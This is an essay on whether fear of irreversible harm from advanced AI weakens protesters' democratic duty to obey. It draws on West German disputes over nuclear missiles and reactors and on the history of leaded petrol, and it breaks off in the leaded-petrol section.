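# Irreversible AI outcomes and civil disobedience as protection of future democratic choice

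## The duty to wait and the reply from irreversible harm

Civil disobedience is public, nonviolent, conscientious lawbreaking meant to change a law, policy or practice. It needs little defence under a dictatorship, where people have few lawful ways to change anything. It is harder to justify in a democracy, where the protesters usually had a vote, a free press and a right to demonstrate, and used them all and lost. A common view is that they then have a duty to wait, which means obeying the decision and seeking its reversal by lawful means.

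Campaigners against the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), some of whom have blockaded the offices of AI companies, can argue that they have a weaker duty to wait than opponents of a new tax. Waiting makes sense only while people can still correct a mistake. A later government can repeal a tax, but if an AI catastrophe left nobody able to correct anything, the campaigners would have no later chance to win.

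### The objection at full strength

Citizens disagree about what is right, and a vote lets them act together anyway, with each person's judgement counting once. Someone who loses the vote and then obstructs the result gives their own judgement more weight than anyone else's. Sincerity does not excuse this, since the winners are sincere too. Being right does little to excuse it either, because the winners also think they are right, and if everyone could disobey when sure of their case, votes would settle nothing.

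The losers also gain from obeying, because they keep their vote, their freedom to argue and their chance of becoming the majority. When they do, they will want the other side to obey in turn, and breaking the law now weakens the habit of obedience they will then need.

Alexis de Tocqueville made this point about taking turns in *Democracy in America*, which he wrote after touring the United States in the 1830s. He argued that Americans respected the law partly because they could hope to change it. A minority might soon become the majority, so it had an interest in showing the respect for legislation that it would later want for its own laws. American citizens saw a bad law as "an evil of transient duration". Political associations in America likewise stayed within the law because their members hoped to win over their opponents. Many European parties were so far from the majority that they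 could never expect its support, so they organised themselves to fight. On his account, a group becomes more dangerous the less chance it has of ever becoming the majority.

This explains why losers do obey, but whether they ought to depends on fairness. If the terms give each side a real chance to govern, a side that accepts the benefits when it wins has no good complaint about the burdens when it loses. Without that chance, the terms are unfair. Tocqueville noted that slaves, servants and paupers on relief had no vote in the America he described, so it would have made no sense to tell a slave to wait for the next election.

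Tocqueville thought the great privilege of the Americans was their ability to repair their faults, but just before saying so he warned that a democracy learns only from experience and that many nations "may forfeit their existence" while they wait for the consequences of their errors. Knowledge Problem's *Repairable Mistakes*, a blog commentary on these chapters, says that mistakes stay repairable only as long as the means of repairing them stay intact.

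In *From the archives*, an essay that *The Economist* commissioned and later reprinted, the philosopher Karl Popper (1988) argued that the whole point of democracy is to make correction possible. He thought political theorists should ask how to constitute a state so that its citizens can get rid of bad rulers without bloodshed, rather than who should rule. His answer was that citizens need the power to dismiss a government by majority vote. He did not think majorities were always right, or even usually right. This strengthens the duty to wait, because showing that the majority has made a mistake does not count against that duty.

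But Popper held that no majority, however large, may abandon the rule of law that lets people dismiss a government. He also wrote that voters are fit to judge a government because they have lived through its time in power and felt the repercussions. This assumes that they are still alive and able to vote, a condition he had no reason to dwell on.

### The reply in five steps

The reply comes from environmental politics. *Democratic Legitimacy, Public Justification and Environmental Direct Action*, an article in the journal *Political Studies*, rejects attempts to justify lawbreaking by building green outcomes into the definition of democracy or of distributive justice. It then offers a different ground. One of the central reasons for losers to accept defeat is that policy is reversible. Much environmental change is not, so environmentalists have to play a "one-shot" strategy, and this lends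 support to direct action even against policies that they recognise as democratically legitimate. The article adds that the reasoning may apply beyond the environment. Carried over to AI, it runs as follows:

1. The duty to wait rests partly on the prospect of correcting the decision later.
2. Some outcomes foreclose correction.
3. AI may bring about such an outcome before the ordinary process of elections, legislation and courts acts.
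4. Disobedience can help to keep the choice open.
5. So the duty to wait is weaker here than in ordinary disputes.

The duty rests only partly on the prospect of correction. It also rests on everyone's equal say, and that support remains, because protesters who are right about irreversibility still put their judgement above their neighbours'. Steps 1 to 3 can therefore remove at most the part of the duty that depends on the prospect of correction. A critic who thinks the duty rests entirely on equal say will reject step 1, and the argument cannot proceed from there. But that position is hard to hold, because it implies that a vote to abolish all future votes binds the losers as firmly as a vote on parking charges.

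Step 3 is partly a claim about speed. Its defenders can cite the pacing problem (law and regulation change more slowly than the technology they govern) and the Collingridge dilemma (a technology is easy to change before its harms are known and hard to change afterward). But the claim is only that AI *may* bring about such an outcome. Almost any large policy has some tiny chance of ending in ruin, and if any chance were enough, nobody would ever have a duty to wait. So defenders have to name a rough threshold of risk and justify it to people who estimate the risk differently. That is awkward, because disagreement over the estimate is probably what divided the voters in the first place.

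If steps 1 to 3 are true, they weaken the duty whether or not protest achieves anything, so step 4 plays no part in weakening it. What protest achieves matters in deciding whether a particular act is permissible.

### Rules that can change and effects that cannot

Step 2 needs more precise terms, which the German political theorist Jannis Andrae supplies in *Rationalität, Demokratie und Reversibilität* (2017), a study of reversibility in democratic theory. Adam Przeworski remarked that the essential feature of democracy is that "nothing is decided definitively". Andrae objects that this remark has real content only if it covers both the rules a majority makes and the effects of those rules.

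A decision is revisable if a later majority can repeal the legal rule, but its effects are reversible only if the earlier state of the world can also be restored. A town that raises its parking charges can lower them next year, and drivers will soon be back where they were. If the town lets a developer fell a 300-year-old oak, it can change its felling policy just as easily, but this won't bring back the oak.

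The loss of the oak is strictly irreversible, because no later decision can undo it. Andrae's standard example is nuclear waste, which would need safe storage for ten thousand years even if a country gave up nuclear power. Other effects are practically irreversible, because people could undo them only at a prohibitive cost. A city that demolishes a listed railway station could build a faithful copy but will probably never find the money. Andrae counts a cost as prohibitive only if it deters a whole society from an alternative it would prefer. Berlin spent more than 100 million euros removing the Palace of the Republic, the old East German parliament building, and Andrae does not count even that as prohibitive.

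Irreversible outcomes of both kinds are common. Andrae's examples include wars, whose deaths cannot be undone, as well as currency reforms and the move from a planned economy to a market one. If every such outcome weakened the duty to wait, the losers of most important votes could claim an exemption. Supporters of AI could claim one too if a vote to ban it passed. They might point to patients who would die without drugs that AI could have found, and those deaths would also be strictly irreversible.

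The reply therefore needs a narrower idea, the foreclosure of choice, meaning an outcome after which citizens can no longer decide the matter, or anything else, for themselves. Human extinction is the clearest case. Another is lock-in, where a state of affairs, such as one group's rule, becomes very hard for anyone to change later. Deaths from a war or from slow medical progress are also permanent, but the country's voters can still dismiss the government and change course. This difference lets an opponent of AI claim a weaker duty to wait without implying that the losers of every other vote can claim the same. The difference is not perfectly clean, because a worldwide ban on AI, if governments enforced it with enough surveillance, might itself become hard to lift.

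### Three readings of the reply

Step 5 is still ambiguous. "The duty is weaker" might mean that the decision has less authority, that the duty stands but something outweighs it, or that disobedience protects democracy itself. Defenders of the reply tend to need different evidence for each meaning.

Majority rule has authority over the minority partly because the minority may later get its turn to govern, and a decision that prevents any future turns lacks that basis for authority. Andrae comes close to this view. He treats revisability as a necessary condition for the legitimacy of majority rule and sets out to defend the thesis that majority decisions with reversible consequences have a higher democratic quality than others. One reason is that who counts as "the people" changes over time. Children and the unborn will live under a decision they had no vote on. Claus Offe and Jürgen Habermas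 raised similar doubts about majority rule in West Germany in the 1980s.

Anyone who reads the reply this way has to show that the possibility of correction is a condition of authority rather than just a welcome feature. Showing that a decision was less democratic is not enough, since a badly made law usually still binds. They also have to say which decision has lost its authority. A blockader typically breaks a law on trespass or obstruction, and nobody thinks such laws threaten the future of democracy. The blockader objects to whatever permits AI development, which may be only the absence of a ban.

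On the outweighing reading, the decision keeps its full authority, but something more important overrides the duty to wait, as a stranger's need for an ambulance overrides a promise to meet a friend. This reading needs no theory of democracy, but it does need numbers, or at least defensible guesses, for how likely the catastrophe is, how bad it would be and how much of the risk the protest would remove. Irreversibility matters here because of option value, the extra worth of keeping a choice open until more is known. If a pause in AI development proves needless, people can end it and will have lost some time, but after a catastrophe nobody can act on the knowledge that the warnings were right. However, the protesters do the weighing themselves, using estimates that most of their fellow citizens may not share, so the objection about equal say applies again.

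The third reading is the most ambitious, and it closely resembles the theory of militant democracy, which concerns whether a democracy may ban parties that would abolish it. In *Weerbare democratie*, the Dutch legal scholar Bastiaan Rijpkema (2015) builds on a 1936 lecture by the constitutional lawyer George van den Bergh. On this account, democracy is a process of self-correction in which people make decisions, live with the consequences and amend what they regret. Abolishing democracy is the one decision they can never peacefully repair, so a democracy may resist it. Rijpkema argues that self-correction depends on regular elections, political competition and free speech, and that a democracy may legitimately ban a party that threatens these.

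If the analogy holds, civil disobedience over AI can draw on the best-established defence of the practice. John Rawls and Ronald Dworkin, who shaped the liberal theory of civil disobedience, tied it to basic rights and constitutional principle. Their defence would cover a threat to the electorate's power to decide anything at all, though it would not ordinarily cover a dispute over technology policy.

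But militant democracy comes with precautions that protesters lack. Rijpkema leaves the final decision on banning a party to an independent court, recommends supranational supervision, and prefers that an authority at some distance from politics request the ban. As a rule of thumb, the state should wait until the danger exceeds the harm the ban does to democracy. These safeguards exist because officials could easily abuse a power to suppress opponents in democracy's name, and self-appointed defenders of democracy could abuse the same claim just as easily. AI companies also differ from van den Bergh's parties in that they do not campaign to abolish elections, so a court would have no anti-democratic manifesto to examine. If their products ended self-government, it might well be by accident.

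A defender of this reading must show that the feared outcome would destroy democracy's ability to correct itself, and that private citizens may step in where institutions have not. The best answer on the second point is probably that protesters have much less power than a court. A blockade cannot ban anything, the police can clear it in an afternoon, and voters can still ignore it. This answer is reasonable for a sit-in but weak for sabotage.

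### From a weaker duty to a permission

If one of these readings succeeds, it weakens one reason against breaking the law but not the others. For example, a nurse stuck behind a roadblock has a claim on the protesters regardless of who won the last vote. In *Expert Report for R. v. Breen*, an opinion for a criminal case, the philosopher Kimberley Brownlee (2023) gives three conditions for morally justified climate activism: just cause, last resort and parsimony, which in its ordinary sense means doing no more than the purpose requires. A weak duty to wait may help protesters meet the first two conditions, but it doesn't help them meet the third.

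The last-resort condition is also harder to meet than it looks. Lawful persuasion takes years, and according to step 3 there may not be that much time. Rawls thought that protesters could stop making lawful appeals once past ones had shown the majority to be immovable or apathetic. A public that has barely heard of the question is not yet either, so campaigners who skip the lawful stage because time is short are relying on a looser condition than his.

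Step 4 matters here because the act must also be likely to help. The case for it depends on how much it reduces the risk, which can't be inferred from the size of the catastrophe. A blockade that delays one company for a morning while its rivals carry on may not reduce the risk at all, and one that turns voters against regulation increases it.

The harm protesters do must also be in proportion to the good. By this test, if the catastrophe is bad enough, even a tiny chance of preventing it will outweigh any traffic jam, any broken window and eventually any injury, so the test would permit nearly everything. To avoid this, a defender of the reply has to treat restraint as a fixed limit on what protesters may do, not as another factor to weigh.

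How an act could help depends on what the protesters want to achieve. Preventive direct action is lawbreaking meant to stop the harmful activity itself, whether or not it persuades anyone. Agenda-setting protest is meant to make the public and its institutions consider a question they have left aside, without dictating the answer. These categories overlap with civil disobedience and with each other. An open, peaceful blockade of a laboratory can stop a day's work and also get the question onto the evening news. Secret sabotage of a data centre is preventive direct action, but it fails the publicity test for civil disobedience.

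Climate campaigners have faced a trade-off between disrupting a damaging activity and getting public attention. According to *Can climate civil disobedience be justified*, blocking a pipeline disrupts the activity and makes it more costly but rarely gets much attention, so campaigners have turned to actions that inconvenience the public. These protesters often break laws they don't object to, such as traffic rules. Brownlee accepts that this can look unjustified, but answers that breaking the law being protested is sometimes impossible or unconscionable. Opponents of AI are often in that position because they object to the lack of a law, which leaves them no law to break in protest.

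The reply supports the two aims unequally. Agenda-setting protest interrupts but leaves the decision to the majority, so the objection that it overrides everyone's equal say is much weaker. However, it is useful only if the public has time to respond, and the more strongly campaigners press step 3, the less time they can say there is. Preventive direct action better fits the fear of running out of time, but it takes the decision away from the majority for as long as it works, so it needs a nearer and more probable catastrophe to justify it.

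In *Environmental Disobedience*, a chapter on illegal environmental activism, Hettinger finds anything beyond civil disobedience very difficult to justify in a democratic society. The chapter does offer one rationale for going further, a critique of democracy as an institution for humans only. Opponents of AI could try a similar argument on behalf of people not yet born, who have no vote on whether to risk irreversible harm.

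## West Germany in the 1980s: majority rule over nuclear missiles and nuclear power

West German political theorists developed much of the argument that the threat of irreversible harm can justify civil disobedience in the early 1980s, during the country's disputes over nuclear power and American nuclear missiles. In both disputes, the losing side feared that the next election would come too late to prevent such harm.

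### The missiles and the blockades

In December 1979 the foreign and defence ministers of NATO, the Western military alliance, decided to station medium-range nuclear missiles in Western Europe while supporting talks between the United States and the Soviet Union on limiting such weapons. This became known as the dual-track decision. The talks failed. On 22 November 1983 the Bundestag, the West German parliament, voted 286 to 226 to go ahead with the deployment, and the United States began to bring in its missiles, including the Pershing II, for which it planned 108 launchers.

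The German Federal Constitutional Court's *Mutlangen decision* (1986), a later ruling on the protests, summarised the critics' case. They argued that the missiles were suited to a first strike because they were accurate, gave little warning and could evade Soviet defences. Soviet leaders might therefore attack first in a crisis, and the missile sites would be obvious targets. Critics also thought technical or human error added to the risk. Supporters, who also believed they were preventing a war, answered that the Soviet Union had already aimed new missiles at Western Europe and would have no reason to negotiate if NATO did nothing.

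It was unclear which side had the majority. Polls often found that most West Germans opposed the missiles, though the results depended on the wording of the questions. But in March 1983, voters elected a coalition that openly intended to station them if the talks failed.

Opponents tried petitions, fasts, church services and vigils, a mass demonstration in Bonn and a human chain across southern Germany. Some also began sitting down in front of military bases. In July 1981 thirteen people chained themselves across the road to a barracks at Großengstingen, a village near a depot of short-range American missiles. The commander sent traffic through a side gate, and the protesters held a press conference, talked to soldiers and stayed until the next day.

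About 700 people came back in August 1982 for a week of blockades, which the American legal scholar Peter Quint describes in *Civil Disobedience and the German Courts* (2008). They camped in five "tent villages" on farmers' fields and worked in affinity groups, circles of up to 15 friends or like-minded people who made every decision unanimously. All participants had to complete a weekend of training in non-violence, in which some of them played the police. The police made at least 400 arrests. Off-duty soldiers and a representative of the conservative Christian Democrats came by to argue with the protesters.

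From autumn 1983 the protest centred on Mutlangen, a small town near Stuttgart with a Pershing II depot. Each blockade usually involved fewer than a hundred people and delayed the army only briefly. In December 1983, for example, about 70 people stopped a convoy of five vehicles for roughly 15 minutes. Rohrmoser (2021), in *»Sicherheitspolitik von unten«*, a history of the Mutlangen protests, lists blockades by pensioners, by judges and by members of the nobility, and one with a concert. He credits Mutlangen with making the sit-down blockade a largely accepted form of protest in Germany.

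### What the courts decided

Prosecutors charged the blockaders with coercion, which under the Penal Code means using force or threats to make someone do something or stop doing it. The act is unlawful only if the use of force for the intended purpose is "reprehensible". The charge could cover sitting in a road because the Federal High Court had extended the meaning of force beyond its ordinary sense in 1969. In a case about a protest against higher tram fares, it held that people who step onto the tracks use force because they put psychological pressure on the driver to stop.

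Lower courts disagreed about whether this covered the missile protests, and some acquitted the protesters. The defendants whose cases reached the Constitutional Court, including a labour court judge, had been fined between 100 and 1,500 marks.

In November 1986 the court's eight judges split four to four on whether criminal courts could treat a peaceful sit-in as force, and split again on whether they could find these sit-ins reprehensible. Under the court's rules a tie means no violation of the constitution, so all but one of the convictions stood. The judges held, however, that a finding of force does not automatically make a sit-in unlawful, so courts have to consider the circumstances. The one successful complainant was a social worker who had sat outside an American barracks at Neu-Ulm, probably for a few minutes, without stopping any vehicles.

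In 1988 the Federal High Court ruled that a protester's long-range aims, such as preventing nuclear war, can affect the sentence but not whether a blockade is reprehensible. In 1995 the Constitutional Court changed its position and held, with three judges dissenting, that merely sitting in the road is not force. It reasoned that the prosecution's reading stretched the statute further than citizens could foresee. In 2011, however, the Constitutional Court accepted convictions where the first stopped car physically blocks the cars behind it.

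The argument from irreversible harm played no part in the protesters' 1995 court victory. People who blocked a road to protest against parking charges could have relied on the same judgment. Under the 1988 ruling, a blockader's fear of an irreversible catastrophe might reduce the fine but had no bearing on guilt.

### The reactors and their waste

The missile protesters took many of their methods from earlier campaigns against nuclear power, which had sometimes turned violent. Rohrmoser contrasts Mutlangen with Brokdorf, a village in northern Germany where construction of a reactor began in the mid-1970s. One court halted the work in 1976 and another let it resume in early 1981. That February about 100,000 people marched to the site despite a ban, and clashes injured around 130 police officers and about as many demonstrators. The reactor began operating in 1986.

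Many opponents of nuclear power feared an accident, but the theorists of majority rule were more interested in nuclear waste. The sociologist Claus Offe, quoted by Andrae, wrote that the waste would shape the lives of future generations for millennia, "literally as a fact of nature". He described military and armaments decisions as a similar case.

### A condition on majority rule

Offe developed the argument in an essay, "Political Legitimation through Majority Rule?". In 1984 he and the political scientist Bernd Guggenberger edited a volume on the same problem, *An den Grenzen der Mehrheitsdemokratie* ("At the Limits of Majority Democracy"). He describes his general approach to institutions in the foreword to *Herausforderungen der Demokratie* (Offe 2003), a collection that reprints the essay. He argues there that the justification for political institutions rests on assumptions about the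 society they operate in. If those assumptions prove false, the institutions' claim to bind people weakens.

The assumption at issue is that people who lose a vote under majority rule can correct the decision later. For a voter who opposed a reactor in 1980, this required a real chance of joining a future majority with the legal power to repeal the decision. Repeal also had to restore most of what she wanted to protect, which was impossible once the reactor had produced spent fuel.

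When this reversibility condition fails, an outvoted citizen loses one of her reasons to obey, though she may have others. Vobruba (2006), in *The Limits of Legitimation*, a study of majority rule in the European Union, names two preconditions for outvoted minorities to accept a decision: a collective identity and a calculation of interests. Irreversibility undermines the calculation, because the losers can no longer expect future wins to make up for this defeat. But their collective identity may remain intact, and someone may go on obeying because these are her fellow citizens and this is how they settle things.

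In a review of *Herausforderungen der Demokratie*, Chaloupek (2004) reports that Offe also worried that political elites who have once won a majority may use it to make their power permanent. He writes that Offe saw three ways to respond to such problems. Theorists could leave the subject alone. They could lower their expectations and value democracy only for party competition and peaceful changes of government, which is close to Popper's position. Or they could keep the original ideal and change the procedures to fit it, as Offe chose to do. Offe suggested more federal and decentralised decisions, stronger proportional representation, and letting citizens decide when to vote on a question and whether to settle it by vote at all. Chaloupek found the last group of ideas vague and not very convincing.

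None of these reforms permits anyone to block a road. A reader could accept Offe's whole argument and conclude only that West Germany needed better procedures for deciding about reactors and missiles.

Such reforms need not make a country less democratic, as a chapter by the Italian philosopher Norberto Bobbio in the 1984 volume helps to show. In *Die Mehrheitsregel*, Bobbio (1981) pointed out that majority rule is not unique to democracies, and that democracies do not use it for all their collective decisions. Aristotle had already noticed that the rulers of an oligarchy also decide by majority among themselves.

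### Habermas on disobedience

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas connected these doubts to lawbreaking in his essay "Civil Disobedience: Litmus Test for the Democratic Constitutional State" (published in English as Habermas, 1985). He wrote it in the autumn of the missile vote, against conservative jurists who regarded the blockades as an attack on the state. Cervera-Marzal (2021), in *Can We Disobey in Democracy?*, explains that Habermas called their position "German Hobbism", after Thomas Hobbes, because they cared only whether the state kept the peace. Habermas thought a constitutional state also expects citizens to obey because they recognise its order as legitimate, so it has to allow that a law passed by correct procedure may still be wrong.

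He therefore saw civil disobedience as a test of a democracy's maturity, and he set strict conditions for it. Protesters must have exhausted lawful means. They must also appeal to constitutional principles, keep to nonviolent, symbolic acts, and accept the legal consequences. The Mutlangen blockaders came close to meeting all these conditions, though people will disagree about whether lawful means were exhausted so soon after a parliamentary vote.

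Habermas was especially concerned with "momentous decisions of an irreversible nature", a phrase that Smith (2008), in *Civil Disobedience and Social Power*, quotes from the essay. Later, in *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), his main work on law and democracy, he describes a majority vote as an interim result in a continuing discussion. The outvoted minority consents to the majority's authority only if it keeps the chance to win people over with better arguments and revise the decision. He says this explains why people regularly have misgivings about majority decisions with irreversible consequences.

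In this passage he explains the misgivings but does not derive a right to disobey from them. His emphasis also differs slightly from the voter's calculation described above. On this account, an irreversible decision takes away the minority's reason to keep arguing. That fits a nuclear war perfectly but nuclear waste less well, because citizens who already have waste can still argue about matters such as where to put it and whether to make more.

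### Dworkin's doubts about policy-based protest

Ronald Dworkin gave the protesters less support in "Civil Disobedience and Nuclear Protest," a paper he presented in 1983 to a conference of the West German Social Democrats in Bonn. He wanted a "working theory" of disobedience that people could apply without first agreeing about the missiles. He therefore sorted protests by the kind of conviction behind them and by how they were supposed to work.

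Integrity-based disobedience means refusing to do what one's conscience forbids. Dworkin's example is the Northerners who hid escaped slaves in defiance of the Fugitive Slave Act. They could not wait for Congress to change the law, because handing someone over even once would have been a grave wrong. Justice-based disobedience opposes a policy that wrongs some people for the benefit of others, as the American civil rights movement opposed segregation. Policy-based disobedience opposes a policy that protesters think is foolish or dangerous for everyone, including the majority that chose it. Dworkin put the missile protests in this group.

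He also distinguished two strategies. A persuasive strategy forces the majority to listen to an argument, in the hope that it will change its mind. A non-persuasive strategy makes the policy more burdensome until the majority gives it up, whatever it thinks of the argument. The second strategy is close to preventive direct action.

Dworkin found civil disobedience hardest to justify when it opposes a policy through pressure rather than persuasion. Someone who protests against injustice can say that the majority has no right to treat a minority this way, however many people voted for it. A policy-based protester can't make that argument, because she accepts that the question is what would be best for everyone, and her judgement on that has no more standing than her neighbour's. If she then penalises her neighbours for judging differently, she rejects majority rule in the sort of case it exists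 for.

He found disobedience meant to persuade easier to defend, since a protester can accept the majority's right to decide and still insist that it hear her first. But he doubted that breaking the law would help people think about nuclear strategy, a complicated subject that West Germans were already debating fiercely.

The facts in the Mutlangen decision suggest that the blockades were meant to persuade. At an American headquarters in Stuttgart in December 1982, about 250 people planned to block the street for only 12 minutes in each hour, and told the police and the American forces beforehand. Delays this short could not make a missile programme too expensive to continue. The army put up with them for years, and some participants probably hoped to wear it down, but the protesters called their blockades symbolic.

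Dworkin's doubt about whether lawbreaking added anything remains. Agenda-setting protest works best when the public has neglected a question, and hardly anyone in West Germany had neglected this one. A defender could plausibly answer that a respectable official who accepts a fine of 1,500 marks gives neighbours a reason to take the danger seriously, even though he offers no new argument, but this effect is hard to measure.

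In a reply also titled *Civil Disobedience and Nuclear Protest*, the philosopher Richard Norman accepted Dworkin's aim but not his conclusion about the missiles. Daniel Markovits, whom Cervera-Marzal quotes, later used nuclear deterrence as evidence against the liberal theory in general. He argued that the theory cannot explain why disobedience over deterrence seems justified to many people, even though the policy lies within a democratic government's authority.

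Although the reversibility condition looks like the missing explanation, it does not give Dworkin his working theory, because the two sides in 1983 would have had to settle their argument about the missiles before they could apply it. The condition lets minorities press harder only when a decision cannot be undone, which would give protesters against missiles an argument that protesters against a new tax lack. But the two sides disagreed about whether the missiles made a nuclear war more or less likely, so they could not have agreed on which choice risked the irreversible outcome.

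Smith raises a similar problem, following the political theorist Lasse Thomassen. People often disagree about which decisions are momentous or irreversible, and civil disobedience is frequently an attempt to change their minds. Smith adds that a society has to decide momentous questions somehow, and that a majority vote may be the only fair and workable method if basic rights are secure and the debate is reasonably fair. He prefers to defend disobedience as a response to unequal social power, which distorts the debate before anyone votes.

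### If the majority may not decide

The constitutional lawyer Reinhold Zippelius went much further with the point that a decision has to be made somehow. In *Aus Politik und Zeitgeschichte*, Zippelius (1987) described a view that had become popular during the protests, that citizens have agreed to majority rule only for normal conditions and that the agreement ends where a minority believes its survival, safety or freedom is at stake.

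Zippelius thought the opposite. People do not usually start civil wars over minor questions, so a binding procedure matters most for the questions they might fight about. If the majority may not decide these, an individual or a minority that claims to know better will, and rival minorities can make the same claim. He gave the old Polish parliament, where a single member could veto a decision, as an example of how destructive this can be.

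The blockaders' own affinity groups gave every member a veto. This works for 15 friends, because anyone who disagrees can stay at home while the others go ahead. But citizens who disagree with their country's decision on stationing missiles cannot opt out of it.

The police carried the blockaders away and the missiles arrived, so the blockaders did not veto anything. Zippelius's objection applies, however, to any constitutional reform that would let a minority block irreversible decisions.

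Zippelius's own theory also leaves some room for the reversibility condition. He justified majority rule by citizens' equal moral standing, not by any greater wisdom of the majority. He described democracy as a process of trial and error whose decisions remain open to revision, and he thought minorities accept decisions more readily because they may criticise them and work to change them. He also held that a majority may not abolish citizens' continuing right to take part in decisions on equal terms, and a nuclear war could permanently end that right.

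He would probably have replied that members of the Bundestag voted for a policy they thought would prevent a nuclear war, not for the war itself. A limit on what majorities may choose does not obviously extend to the risks of their choices. For citizens who rejected the political system as a whole, Zippelius defended a right to emigrate. A right to emigrate is little help to someone who fears a war across Europe, and no help to people who will be born near a nuclear waste store in a thousand years.

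### Irreversible effects on both sides

Critics can also object that the condition is far too broad. Andrae cites two economists who name Margaret Thatcher's reforms in Britain and the settlement policy of Israel's Likud governments as decisions that restricted what later governments could do.

Limiting the condition to decisions that take away later choices avoids this problem, but it excludes the standard example, nuclear waste, because each generation can still vote on how to store it, what to spend on it and whether to produce more. Under this narrower condition, a protester against the missiles in 1983 could claim a weaker duty to wait, while a protester at Brokdorf could do so only by pointing to something worse than waste. Offe and Andrae treat waste as a model case because they are concerned with fairness to later generations, which is a serious concern but a different one from whether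 those generations can still decide.

Doing nothing can also be irreversible. Supporters of the missiles feared that without them Western Europe would become open to Soviet pressure or attack, and no later vote could have undone a lost war. On energy, Andrae argues that the reversible option is better in the long run, since a society that has avoided nuclear power can still adopt it later, whereas a society that has used it keeps the waste. This argument is decisive only if the alternative does no permanent harm, and West Germany's main alternative was coal, which killed people through air pollution. Coal also added carbon dioxide to the atmosphere, though Andrae regards the irreversibility of global warming as very uncertain.

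### Higher thresholds and open options

One way to rescue the condition is to require more than a simple majority for irreversible decisions. About 56 per cent of those who voted in the Bundestag in November 1983 supported the missiles, so a two-thirds rule would have blocked them. Many constitutions already use such a rule for amendments. But a two-thirds rule lets a minority of just over a third decide, as Zippelius feared, and it favours whichever option counts as doing nothing. In 1983 somebody would have had to rule that stationing the missiles was irreversible and that leaving the Soviet missiles unanswered was not.

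Another proposal is a duty to keep options open. The majority still decides, but it must choose the more reversible of two acceptable policies, or at least explain why it did not. Andrae drafts a hypothetical constitutional article on reversibility. Article 20a of the German constitution already mentions responsibility toward future generations, and the Constitutional Court applied it in its 2021 climate ruling. Such a duty is easier to reconcile with equal say because it gives no group a veto. It also suits nuclear power well, since a parliament could refuse to license new reactors until it had found a site for the waste.

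The duty is less useful in the case of the missiles. NATO could claim to have followed it already, since it offered to negotiate for four years before stationing any missiles and could remove them later. The critics feared what might happen in the meantime.

### After the missiles and the reactors

In December 1987 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The United States had removed its Pershing II missiles from West Germany by the early 1990s.

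The 1983 decision was therefore revisable, and its physical effects were mostly reversible. An exception was an accident near Heilbronn in January 1985, when the motor of a Pershing II caught fire and killed three American soldiers. A nuclear war would have been irreversible on a vast scale, but it did not happen.

The absence of nuclear war does not prove the critics wrong about the risk, because even if the missiles had brought a one in ten chance of war, peace would still have been much more likely than war. The treaty also does not show who was right about how to get rid of the missiles. Supporters of the dual-track decision say the Soviet Union gave up its missiles because NATO had stationed some to trade for them. Members of the peace movement say public pressure helped make disarmament possible, and many historians give much of the credit to Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985.

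The same coalition won again in January 1987, so the losing side of 1983 did not get its way through the next election either. The decisive negotiations took place between Washington and Moscow. Anyone who had told the blockaders to wait would have been right about the missiles, but for reasons that had little to do with West German voters changing their minds. Arms control also proved reversible, as the United States withdrew from the INF Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking it.

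Opponents of nuclear power had an experience much closer to how democracy is ordinarily supposed to work, because they waited, became a majority and changed the rule. The Greens, a party that grew partly out of the protests, entered the federal government in 1998, and in 2002 parliament passed a law to phase out the reactors. A new majority extended the reactors' operating lives in 2010 but reversed itself in 2011, after the accident at Fukushima in Japan. The last three reactors closed in April 2023.

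The phase-out law came more than twenty years after the march on Brokdorf, though, and the reactors produced waste throughout. Germany still has no final repository for its most radioactive waste. The harm from waiting grew a little each year, and opponents could predict much of it. Waiting for the missiles to go was a different kind of risk, because it would lead to either very little harm or the loss of nearly everything, and nobody could say how likely each outcome was.

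The phase-out has now left supporters of nuclear power on the losing side. Operators are dismantling the closed reactors, so a future majority that wanted nuclear power back could repeal the law quickly but would probably have to build new plants.

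## Leaded petrol and the Collingridge dilemma

Opponents of nuclear power in West Germany knew that reactors would leave lasting waste, and only had to persuade others that it mattered. Critics of a new technology often have a harder task, because nobody can yet say how much harm it will do. This is one half of the Collingridge dilemma, which the British scholar David Collingridge set out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Leaded petrol, on sale somewhere in the world for almost a century, is a good test case for it.

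### A known poison in a new fuel

In the early 1920s General Motors wanted to sell more powerful engines, but these engines "knocked", meaning that the fuel ignited too early. In December 1921 the General Motors chemist Thomas Midgley found that adding a little tetraethyl lead to the fuel stopped the knocking. Drivers in Ohio could buy leaded petrol from February 1923, according to *ETHYL*, a history of the dispute over leaded petrol. General Motors, DuPont and Standard Oil set up a company to make the additive, which they called Ethyl, and kept the word "lead" out of its advertising.

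Doctors had known since Roman times that lead damages the mind. Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, describe how a chemistry professor warned the US Public Health Service in 1922 that lead dust would collect on busy streets. The Surgeon General then asked the chairman of General Motors whether the company had considered public health. Midgley replied that it had thought very seriously about the question but had no experimental data. He was still confident that the average street would contain too little lead to detect.

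In October 1924 five workers who made the additive at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died within about a week, and some 35 others had severe symptoms. At least six more workers had died at plants belonging to DuPont and General Motors. Several cities and states banned the fuel, as *Ethyl lead gas history* recounts, and the Surgeon General called a conference in Washington in May 1925.

Industry speakers blamed the deaths on careless workers and said that the public faced quite different conditions. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that lead poisoning would develop so slowly that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed. Alice Hamilton, the country's leading authority on lead, pointed out that nobody could control conditions across a whole country the way a manager can in a factory. Frank Howard of the Ethyl company called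 the additive an "apparent gift of God" and asked whether the nation should give it up because some animals had died in some experiments. Howard put the burden of proof on the critics, who thought the company should have to show that its product was safe.

Ethyl suspended sales while a committee of scientists investigated. The committee had seven months and studied 252 garage attendants, chauffeurs and factory workers. It found "no good grounds" for a ban but warned that wider use and longer exposure might prove more harmful, and it urged the government to continue the research. The government did not, and for the next 40 years Ethyl and General Motors carried out and paid for all the studies of the additive.

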